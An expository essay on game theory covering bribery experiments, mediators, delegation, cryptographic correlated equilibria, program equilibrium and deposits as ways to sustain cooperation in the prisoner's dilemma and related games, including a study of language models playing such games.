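*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna published in 2017 with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich. In it, 274 people in Canada played in groups of four to seven. Each round, players divided an endowment between themselves and a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied and shared out equally. One player, the leader, could use taxes to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader, who chose whether to punish each player, accept the player's payment or do nothing.

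A selfish leader has good reason to prefer bribes. With five players and a multiplier of 1.5, he gets 0.3 points for each point put in the pool and a full point for each point given to him as a bribe. Contributions to the pool fell by 25% when bribery was possible. Leaders with stronger powers to punish had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe, although such powers usually raise contributions when leaders can't take bribes.

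The researchers then revealed either only the leaders' contributions to the pool or everything the leaders did. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far contributions fell below those in the version without bribery.

| Leader's power and pool's multiplier | Bribery | Contributions visible | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak leader, low multiplier** | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| **Strong leader, low multiplier** | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
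| **Weak leader, high multiplier** | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Strong leader, high multiplier** | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Full visibility undid most of the damage, except where the leader was weak and the pool unproductive. There it didn't help, and showing only the leader's contributions made matters worse. Muthukrishna explains that seeing what others do helps only if people have a norm against bribery or a leader strong enough to act on it, and that otherwise they learn that everyone takes bribes.

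These results best fit Basu's emphasis on expectations. The group had a new leader every round, so players couldn't vote out a corrupt leader or punish him later, but contributions still rose when players could see what leaders did. Because leaders changed every round, the experiment can't show whether voting or a boycott would have worked. The instructions also used neutral language, so a leader who took a payment broke no stated rule, and people who would refuse a real bribe may have accepted. Leaders who had lived in more corrupt countries were somewhat more likely to accept bribes, while those whose families came from such countries were somewhat less likely to.

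A dishonest enforcer may also make people trust each other less. In *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people* (Spadaro, Molho and colleagues, 2022), 503 participants watched someone report the results of ten dice rolls. He earned money whenever his number matched another player's, and he claimed either one match or an implausible ten. He then became the third party who could punish players in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants who had seen him claim ten matches trusted their partner, a stranger who had done nothing, slightly less (4.91 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale). Spadaro and colleagues estimate that this loss of trust in turn reduced cooperation. The effect is small, but it supports Strulovici's point that people need to believe the enforcer is honest, and suggests that they need this belief even to trust each other.

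## A mediator who keeps his word in a single prisoner's dilemma

An enforcer deters cheating by making cheats worse off, and he needs a reason to do so. A mediator takes nothing from anyone, but if the players can rely on him to follow the plan he announces, he may be able to get two selfish strangers to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Whether he succeeds depends on how much he can do besides talk to them.

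### Advice alone

Suppose a mediator visits Tanya and Cinque in their cells and can only advise them. He picks a pair of recommendations, perhaps at random, and privately tells each prisoner only their own. Both know the probabilities he uses. His plan is a *correlated equilibrium* if neither prisoner can gain by ignoring a recommendation while the other follows theirs. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev trace the idea to game theorist Robert Aumann's 1974 work and give a simple test for such equilibria in games with two players and two moves each.

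Advice of this kind works in Hindriks and Guala's example, in which two people can each use a piece of land or keep away from it. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1. A mediator can toss a coin to decide which of them to tell to use the land, and tell the other to keep away. The person told to use it would get 1 instead of 2 by keeping away, and the person told to keep away would get 0 instead of 1 by using it. Both therefore follow the advice, and each gets 1.5 on average.

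In the prisoner's dilemma he can achieve nothing. Suppose he sometimes advises Tanya to stay silent, and let p be the probability, when he does so, that he has given Cinque the same advice. If Cinque follows his advice, Tanya's average payoffs are

silence: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

confession: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

She gains a point by confessing whatever p is, so no plan that ever recommends silence is a correlated equilibrium. The only correlated equilibrium is to advise both prisoners to confess, which they would do anyway. The same proof works for any dominated move, because a move that does worse against everything the others might do also does worse on average.

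Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that once a player has received such advice, nothing he does can affect the other player's move. A mediator who wants Tanya to stay silent must therefore make Cinque's move depend on hers.

### A lawyer who arranges the meetings

Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, also lets the mediator decide who moves first and see what each player does. He still cannot move for the players, pay them or hold them to a promise. The idea builds on work by Nishihara (1997, 1999), who showed that players may cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if they don't know who moves first but learn of any earlier defection.

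In Salcedo's version, the prisoners hire a lawyer who schedules their meetings with the prosecutor and attends them. They give him these instructions:

- Choose at random, with equal chances, which of us meets the prosecutor first.
- Advise each of us to stay silent, unless the other has already confessed.
- If the other has confessed, advise confession.
- Tell us nothing else.

Suppose Cinque follows the lawyer's advice, and the lawyer advises Tanya to stay silent. She can't tell whether she is choosing first, or choosing second after Cinque has stayed silent. The table shows her payoffs, assuming the prosecutor keeps his promises.

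| | Tanya is first (1/2) | Tanya is second (1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays silent** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Confesses** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If she is first and confesses, the lawyer advises Cinque to confess too, and both get 1. If she is second, Cinque can no longer react and she gets 3. In general, silence is at least as good as confession if

R ≥ (T + P) ÷ 2.

For the plan to work, a player must gain no more by betraying a silent partner (T − R) than each player loses when both confess instead of staying silent (R − P). With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, both differences are 1, so the condition only just holds. If T were 3.1, Tanya would average 2.05 by confessing and the plan would fail.

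The threat in the plan is credible because punishing Cinque is in Tanya's own interest. The lawyer advises her to confess only when Cinque has already confessed, and she then gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent.

The plan also depends on the prisoners not knowing the order. If Tanya knew that she was second, she would confess and get 3. Cinque would foresee this and confess first. Let θ be the probability she gives to being first. Confessing then brings θP + (1 − θ)T on average, so she stays silent if

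θ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

The right-hand side is also the lowest discount factor at which a fixed pair can cooperate in a repeated game. A defector in a repeated game expects punishment in the next round, which counts with weight δ, whereas with the mediator she expects it from a partner who has yet to move, which counts with weight θ. Salcedo notes this parallel but also its limit, since both players in a repeated game can have a δ of 0.9, while the mediated players' chances of being first must add up to 1. If the temptation were 4, each would need a θ of at least 2/3, which no order of meetings could give to both. Salcedo proves that no arrangement can do better than such a mediator without repetition, side payments, binding agreements or delegation.

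Keeping the order secret may be hard in practice. Salcedo's model leaves out the time of day, and it is an open question how much of the result would hold if the players had clocks. A prisoner who meets the mediator at nine in the morning will guess that she is first, and one who meets the mediator at five in the afternoon will guess that he is second. With the payoffs 3, 2 and 1, a prisoner will confess if he thinks it even slightly more likely than not that the other went first.

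A prisoner's decision to stay silent must also be final. In the original story, prisoners have until the next morning to leave a note with the jailer, so Tanya could refuse the offer in front of the lawyer and confess after he left. Salcedo rules this out by assuming that nobody can reverse a move.

### When the lawyer hides a betrayal

So far the lawyer has followed his instructions perfectly. Suppose instead that he passes on a betrayal only with probability q, and otherwise advises the second prisoner to stay silent as if nothing had happened. If Tanya confesses, she is punished only if she went first and the lawyer reports it, which has a probability of q/2. Her average payoff is T − (q/2)(T − P), so she stays silent if

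q ≥ 2(T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With the payoffs 3, 2 and 1, q must be 1, so the plan fails if she thinks there is any chance that the lawyer would cover for her. Other payoffs allow a lower q. In Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer's experiment with registered traders, T was 20, R was 10 and P was −1, so the lawyer would have to report about 95% of betrayals (20/21). With Kamei and Nesterov's payoffs of 30, 25 and 10, half would be enough.

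A lawyer who takes bribes is unlikely to reach 95%. If Tanya confesses first, she gets 3 if the lawyer hides it and 1 if he doesn't, so she would pay up to 2 points for his silence. Cinque loses only 1 point if nobody warns him, and he can't make a counter-offer because he doesn't know she has confessed.

Cinque can't easily find out afterwards whether the lawyer lied, either. If he stayed silent and Tanya confessed, the lawyer may have hidden her confession, or she may have met the lawyer after Cinque did. The secrecy that makes the plan work also protects a dishonest lawyer. Unless Cinque can later learn the order of the meetings, the lawyer's reputation gives him little reason to be honest.

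### A mediator who plays for his clients

The prisoners have to make their own confessions, but in many other situations a player can let an agent or a computer program act for him. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators who do this in papers published in 2006 and 2009. The mediator asks the players to let him move for them and commits to a plan for every possible set of players who accept. Any player may decline and move for himself.

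In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz do not let this mediator change the game, force anybody to act or pay, or forbid any move. They set these limits because a mediator who could see every move and impose unlimited fines would solve the problem trivially, but few real situations have such a mediator. Whatever the players decide, the result is one of the four cells of the original game.

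The mediator gives each player in the prisoner's dilemma a third move, which is to delegate the choice to him. He cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for his client if only one does.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

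Row does better by delegating than by cooperating, whatever Column does. Delegating is as good as defecting if Column cooperates or defects, and better if Column delegates. It therefore *weakly dominates* defecting, which means it is never worse and sometimes better. Row doesn't need to trust Column, because if Column defects, the mediator defects on Row's behalf.

Both players delegating is an equilibrium, since a player who leaves the mediator drops from 2 to 1 or 0. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating alone still gets 1. But it is fragile, because if Column delegates with any probability p above zero, Row gains p points on average by delegating instead of defecting.

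The mediator can remove the bad equilibrium by promising a payment. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz describe a 2004 result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that a reliable outsider who can commit to payments can make each player's strategy in any Nash equilibrium dominant, without paying anything in the end. Suppose the mediator promises 0.1 points to any client whose partner does not delegate. Delegating against a defector then brings 1.1 points instead of 1, so delegating is strictly better than defecting, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore delegate, and the mediator never has to pay.

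### How reliable he must be

One way this mediator can fail is by cooperating for a lone client, which lets the defector off. If he defects only with probability q, a player who defects against his client gets P with probability q and T otherwise. Delegating is then at least as good as defecting if q is at least (T − R) ÷ (T − P). This is half of what the lawyer needs, because the lawyer can respond to a betrayal only if the traitor moves first, while this mediator always knows who has delegated before he moves.

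The mediator may also betray a client. Suppose both players delegate, and Row thinks that with probability 1 − q the mediator will secretly cooperate for Row and defect for Column. Row then gets 2q on average by delegating and 1 by defecting, so delegating is better if q is more than 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is (P − S) ÷ (R − S). The table gives all three thresholds for the running example and the two experiments.

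| T, R, P, S | Lawyer reports a betrayal | Mediator punishes a defector | Mediator stays loyal to a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3, 2, 1, 0** | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| **20, 10, −1, −10** | 95% | 48% | 45% |
| **30, 25, 10, 5** | 50% | 25% | 25% |

These figures for loyalty assume that the mediator betrays a client only when both players delegate. If he would also betray a client whose opponent defects, that client gets q on average instead of 1, and delegating is no longer safe. Row should then delegate only if the probability p that Column delegates satisfies q(1 + p) > 1. If q is 0.8, p must be more than 1/4. A slightly dishonest mediator can still be worth using, but each player must also have some confidence that the other will delegate.

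The mediator's clients can detect a betrayal more easily than the lawyer's can. A client whose mediator follows the plan gets 3, 2 or 1, so anyone who delegated and got 0 knows that the mediator broke his word.

A mediator who expects more clients has a reason to be honest. The players meet only once, but he may serve a new pair every round. Suppose he charges each player 0.25 when both delegate, which leaves them 1.75 each. Column would pay him up to 1 point to betray Row, since Column would get 3 instead of 2 before the fee. If nobody hired him after that, he would lose 0.5 points in every later round, a loss worth 0.5δ ÷ (1 − δ) now. He stays honest if this is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least 2/3. The victim must also be able to convince later clients that the mediator cheated, so his reputation depends on good records, as a merchant's does.

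### Two agents instead of one mediator

Two players don't need to share a mediator if each can hire an agent who recognises the other's agent. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible lawyer, or do without one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. Hiring a flexible lawyer weakly dominates every other choice, for the same reason that delegating did, and if both spouses hire one they cooperate.

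Conditional promises like these can contradict each other or leave the outcome undecided. If two shops each promise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices can keep both promises. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both keep the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of moves keeps both. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by letting a commitment depend only on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting move. The flexible lawyer looks at whom the other spouse has hired, so every pair of choices has exactly one result.

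Their main theorem covers any game with two players and a finite number of moves. If the players have enough such commitments to choose from, they can reach, in equilibrium, any average result that gives each player at least the average amount he can guarantee himself whatever the other does. In the running example this amount is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. The players can therefore get 2 each. Row can also get 2.5 and Column 1, if both cooperate half the time and Row exploits Column the other half.

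In the proof, each player commits by submitting a description of the agreement he wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two descriptions match, they bind both players. A fixed rule adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum as a random draw. In the example, a draw below 0.5 could mean that both cooperate, and any other draw could mean that Row defects and Column cooperates. If Row submits 0.7 and Column 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the draw is 0.3, and both cooperate. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other chose his number at random.

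If the descriptions differ, both players make their fallback moves. Each chooses the fallback that holds the other to his minimum, and in the prisoner's dilemma that move is to defect. A player who asks for a different agreement therefore gets at most 1, so even Column cannot gain by rejecting the lopsided deal. The commitments are voluntary. A player can instead make his move directly, and the other player's commitment cannot depend on which move he picks.

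Kalai and colleagues call this a *commitment folk theorem*, after the folk theorem for repeated games, which gives the same range of payoffs to players who are patient enough. Binding commitments can thus replace a long relationship, whereas Salcedo's lawyer could replace one only for some payoffs. Its weakness, like the original's, is that it allows so many equilibria that it doesn't predict which one the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with piles of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the parties to agree on a contract by talking first.

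Kalai and colleagues describe the commitments as mathematical constructs and leave open which of them would be natural in real life. The theorem also assumes that players can't escape a commitment once they have made it. Someone has to hold them to it, unless a technical protocol can do so.

### Plans that groups cannot defeat

In 1959 Aumann proposed a stricter test than Nash's, which considers only players who change their strategy alone. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can change strategies together in a way that benefits every member. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players gain if they switch to cooperating together.

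Monderer and Tennenholtz adapted this test to games with a mediator. In a *strong mediated equilibrium*, everyone delegates, and no group of players can all do better by playing for themselves, given how the mediator would then play for the others. Mutual cooperation passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who leaves alone gets at most 1, and if both leave, no combination of moves gives both more than 2.

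Larger groups are harder to protect. Suppose three players each have 1 point, which they can keep or contribute to a common fund. The fund doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the three, including anyone who gave nothing. Each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor and gives every player 2/3 of a point. The table shows how much each player gains compared with a game in which nobody contributes.

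| Number who contribute | Each contributor gains | Each non-contributor gains |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1 | – |
| **2** | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| **1** | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| **0** | – | 0 |

Suppose the mediator contributes for his clients only if all three delegate. A player who leaves alone then gets no more than 0. If two leave, they can't both get more than 1/3. Everyone gets 1 by delegating, so delegating is a strong mediated equilibrium.

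But the mediator must be willing to hurt loyal clients. If one player leaves, the mediator's plan requires him to leave the other two with nothing, even though each would gain 1/3 if he contributed for them. A mediator who put his clients' interests first would contribute. The third player would expect this and stay out, since he gains 4/3 by free riding and only 1 by joining. This conflict does not arise in the two-player game, because defecting is the best thing the mediator can do for a lone client.

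Some groups are too powerful for any mediator to deter. *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, by Peleg and Procaccia, describes an election in which five voters each name one of four candidates. Two voters support A. The other three all like A least, but each has a different favourite, so A wins with two votes. The mediator can stop a single voter from leaving by having the other four vote for the candidate that voter likes least. But if the three who dislike A agree to vote for the same rival, that rival wins however the mediator uses the other two votes.

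A mediator can do more if he also sees the actions of players who did not delegate to him. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study mediators with different amounts of information and find that, in a very wide class of games, some of them can make fair and efficient results stable even against groups of players who deviate together. The name comes from network routers, which see the messages that pass through them. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the mediator needs to know only who has delegated.

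### Programs that learn to delegate

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested mediators with computer programs that learn by trial and error. Each program played for its own payoff and learned only from its own experience. The mediator was another program that learned alongside them. In its simplest version, which they call naive, it tried to maximise the total payoff of the players that had delegated to it.

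They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 2, 0 and −5. Salcedo's lawyer could not help with these payoffs, because the average of 7 and 0 is more than 2. Without a mediator, the two players learned to cooperate less than 1% of the time. With the naive mediator, they delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when both players had delegated and about 1% when only one had. Nobody had programmed it to punish defectors, and it defected for a lone client because that was best for the client.

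The naive mediator did worse in the three-player game with the common fund. It learned to contribute for any two clients, and the third player could exploit this by staying out. The players delegated about 66% of the time and got 65% of the highest possible total. Both figures are close to the two-thirds expected in theory if two players delegate and one free-rides, since the three then gain 4/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2 points out of a possible 3.

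Ivanov and colleagues then trained a mediator with two extra requirements: clients should not do better by leaving, and outsiders should not do better than they would by joining. When the mediator has two clients, its best plan under these rules is to contribute for them with probability 3/4. A free rider then gains 3/4 × 4/3 = 1 on average, the same as by joining. The mediator can't contribute more often without encouraging free riding, and contributing less often would needlessly hurt the two clients.

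| | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 players** | 1% | 65% | 89% |
| **10 players** | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| **25 players** | 0% | 1% | 82% |

The table shows the share of the possible gain that the players achieved. With three players, the constrained mediator contributed for two clients 77% of the time, close to the predicted 75%. The naive mediator was almost useless in the larger groups.

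In a version of the game with many rounds, three players who could leave the mediator after any round achieved 15% of the possible gain with the naive mediator and 48% with the constrained one. When players who delegated were committed for ten rounds, these figures rose to 96% and 99%. A longer commitment gives the mediator more freedom, because delegating only has to be worthwhile on average over the whole period.

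Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the best joint behaviour was obvious, so that the players' incentives were the only difficulty. The experiments therefore show that a mediator can learn to prevent free riding, but they don't test whether it could also work out what its clients should do in a complicated situation.

### Language models with a choice of mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with other ways of supporting cooperation. The players were six large language models released in 2024 and 2025, each instructed to maximise its own points. They played four games in every combination, including with copies of themselves, and made more than 50,000 decisions. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The others were a three-player public-goods game, a game about trusting a partner with an investment, and a game in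 which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price.

The models played each game without help and under several arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again after each round with a probability of 80%.
- **Reputation.** Partners changed every round, but players could see each other's recent history. In one version they also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.
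- **Mediators.** Players could delegate a single game to a mediator with a published plan.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree to pay each other points depending on the moves they made.

In the last two cases, the models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect. They then decided whether to use it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each arrangement can support full cooperation, though the proof for reputation with the shorter history uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in every case. The table shows the average share of the gain from full cooperation that the models achieved. The last column shows a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common and the others died out. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

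| Arrangement | All six models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, longer history** | 23% | – |
| **Reputation, shorter history** | 32% | – |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediators** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Without help, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time, so the gains under the other arrangements can't come from a general willingness to cooperate. The models usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs and what they expected the others to do.

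Reputation did worst, and the longer history did not help. In theory, players need to know about a partner's earlier partners to tell a cheat from someone who punished a cheat. The models often treated a stranger without a history better than a partner who had just cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good.

The mediators did not reach 100% at first because some of the proposals were bad and some models failed to use good mediators. Delegating to the proposed mediator was a Nash equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, and less often in the other two games. The three best models averaged about 86% of the possible gain, while Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, got 58% and GPT-4o got 24%. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant move but chose at random anyway,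 to "stay unpredictable".

Unlike a mediator, the contracts could move points from one player to another. A contract that makes a defector pay his partner 1.5 points works like the fine of 1.5 in Hurwicz's legal game, except that nobody can refuse to pay. These transfers made cooperation easier to support, but they also let some models get more than an equal share. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff when it answered without reasoning first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous and averaged 56%.

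In this experiment, software carried out every mediator's plan exactly as the models had voted for it, so players didn't have to worry that a mediator would betray them. The remaining gap between mediators and contracts came mainly from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often declined to delegate to the mediator. The gap disappeared in the simulation once the more successful models had replaced these two.

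## Doing without a trusted intermediary

A mediator helps players only if they expect him to follow his plan. Instead of looking for an honest one, players can try to do his work themselves or have a machine do it. If he only gave advice, two players can use cryptography to generate the same advice without him. If he moved for them, they need another way to commit to their moves, such as a program they can't change or money they lose if they deviate.

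### Drawing the advice in private

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves.

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Row drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, exactly one driver swerves. In a third, each swerves with probability 1/2 and gets 2.5 on average. If the drivers toss a coin in public to decide who swerves, each gets 3 on average.

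A mediator can do better than the coin by advising each driver privately. Suppose he picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, and gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on. He gets (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 on average by swerving and (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5 by driving on, so he has no reason to disobey. The plan is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Each driver averages (4 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.33, so their combined average is 6.67, compared with 6 for the coin.

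The advice must stay private, because a driver who learned that the mediator had told both to swerve would drive on. This makes the mediator hard to replace. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that two players with unlimited computing power who only talk to each other can't do better than choose among the ordinary equilibria, as the coin does. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, got round this by assuming that neither player has enough computing power to break a good code. If Ana and Bruno are the drivers, their method works as follows:

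1. Ana shuffles the three pairs of advice and encrypts every entry separately, so that only she can decrypt it. She sends Bruno the encrypted list. The encryption uses fresh random numbers each time, so two copies of "swerve" look different.
2. Bruno picks a pair at random. He scrambles Ana's half of it further, which changes how it looks but not what it decrypts to, and sends it back.
3. Ana decrypts it and reads her advice. Because of the scrambling, she can't tell which pair Bruno picked.
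4. Ana sends Bruno his half of all three pairs, in the shuffled order, with the random numbers she used to encrypt them. He looks up his advice and checks it against the encrypted list.

Bruno learns nothing extra in the last step. Two of his three entries are "swerve", and he can't tell which of them goes with "drive on" for Ana.

Ana could cheat by filling the list with three copies of the pair she likes best. So she must give Bruno a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces him, without revealing the order, that she prepared the list correctly. Bruno similarly proves that he picked from her list. The exchange takes five messages.

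Cryptography can't make anyone finish, though. Ana learns her advice before Bruno learns his, and she could stop there if she disliked it. But they would still have to play Chicken, and Bruno plans to drive on if she stops or he catches her cheating, which leaves her with at most 1. If she finishes, she expects 2.5 when her advice is to swerve and 5 when it is to drive on, so she never gains by stopping. The threat is credible because Ana does best to swerve if she expects Bruno to drive on, and Bruno does best to drive on if he expects her to swerve. In other games the punishment might hurt the punisher too, so Dodis and colleagues also prove a version that uses only credible threats.

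The players must still trust the encryption. Two of the methods that Dodis and colleagues suggest, ElGamal and Goldwasser–Micali, would fail against a large enough quantum computer. Larger groups can avoid this risk. Dodis and Rabin report in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that a group whose members can exchange messages privately can do a mediator's calculations securely, however much computing power anyone has, as long as fewer than a third of the members cheat.

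None of this helps Tanya and Cinque. A mediator could simulate any conversation between them and give each the advice it would have produced. So a mediator who only advises could achieve anything two players can achieve by talking before a game, and in the prisoner's dilemma he can achieve only mutual confession. Bruno's kind of threat is useless here, because the worst one prisoner can do to the other is confess, and each expects that anyway.

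### Programs that read each other

To replace a mediator who moves for his clients, the players need a way to make each move depend on the other's plan. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player hand in a computer program that will choose the move. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file, so one program can read another. Suppose both players hand in this one:

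*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Row hands in anything else, the texts differ, so Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing his program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s.

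Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. Each program carries out an agreed plan if all the programs' texts match, and punishes any player whose text differs. The result resembles the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, except that the programs choose their moves independently instead of sharing a random draw.

The lawyer in Salcedo's paper leaves the prisoners free to move as they like. Salcedo classifies program equilibrium, by contrast, as a form of commitment. A player commits when he hands in his program, because he can't change his mind between then and when the program moves.

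The original program compares texts rather than behaviour, so if Column adds a blank line to his copy, both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warn that a population of such programs would split into groups that defect against each other. A player could list several acceptable texts, but he would have to think of them all beforehand.

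It would be better to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way, but no general method can decide whether two programs do. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium*, avoid this problem by restricting players to a simple language in which a strategy can depend on what the others do. Two such players can cooperate even if their programs' texts differ. But conditional strategies can be consistent with several outcomes or with none, and then the programs don't determine what happens.

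### Proofs and simulations

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, as long as its logic proves only true statements. What it does against another FairBot is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. In fact they cooperate, for the following reasons:

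1. By its own instructions, FairBot will cooperate with a copy of itself if there is a proof that it does.
2. This can be proved just by reading the program.
3. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 covers statements of this kind. If a logical system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", it can also prove the statement.
4. So there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and both programs find it.

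Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program can only search for proofs up to a certain length, but two FairBots still cooperate if that limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

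Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. Suppose a cautious program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and a trusting one cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The outcome when they meet was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it with a symmetry argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. The cautious one never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, and the trusting one cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

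Proofs are of little use against a program too complicated to reason about. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes running the other program instead and copying what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's program has a small probability ε of cooperating without running the other program. If ε is 0.1, a chain of simulations ends after ten programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players' programs cooperate.

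ε must not be too large, since it is also the chance that a defector escapes punishment. Against this program, a player who always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no more than 2 if ε is at most 1/2. In general, the chance of punishment, 1 − ε, must be at least (T − R) ÷ (T − P), which is also the lowest discount factor at which a fixed pair can cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies.

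Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that programs based on proofs and programs based on simulation cooperate with each other, if PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's occasional unconditional cooperation. But the program that compares texts defects against all of them.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those may simulate two more. If ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations tends to grow and may never stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this problem by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that comparing the programs' texts can. Someone has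 to supply these numbers, so the players still need to trust a source outside the game, though only in a small way.

All of these programs depend on the other player running the program whose text was shown. Suppose Row can show Column a program that cooperates and then run one that defects. Column's program can't respond to a change it can't detect, so Row gains a point by switching. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, the only outcomes in which no player gains by switching programs are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is mutual defection. Testing the other program isn't enough either, because a player can write one that passes the tests and defects when the real game begins. Players who can't inspect the machine must therefore trust whoever runs it.

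### Deposits and escrow

Players can also commit to cooperating by leaving deposits that they lose if they defect. Hurwicz's fine failed because a defector could refuse to pay it, but he can't withhold a deposit he has already handed over. Losing a deposit of D points lowers a defector's payoffs as the fine was meant to, so cooperating dominates if D is more than 1. For other payoffs, D must exceed both T − R and P − S.

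Giving the forfeited deposit to the victim doesn't change this threshold. With a deposit of 2, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, the same as if both had cooperated. But a player could then gain 2 points by falsely accusing an honest partner, so someone has to find out what happened.

Mistakes make deposits more expensive. Suppose a cheat loses his deposit D with probability p, and an honest player loses his with probability w because of a wrong report. Cheating raises the average loss by (p − w)D, so D must be at least 1 ÷ (p − w) to deter it. The table shows the smallest deposit that works and the average payoff for two honest players, assuming nobody else receives the money they forfeit.

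| Cheats who lose the deposit | Honest players who lose it | Deposit needed | Honest player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| **80%** | 0% | 1.25 | 2 |
| **90%** | 10% | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| **70%** | 30% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
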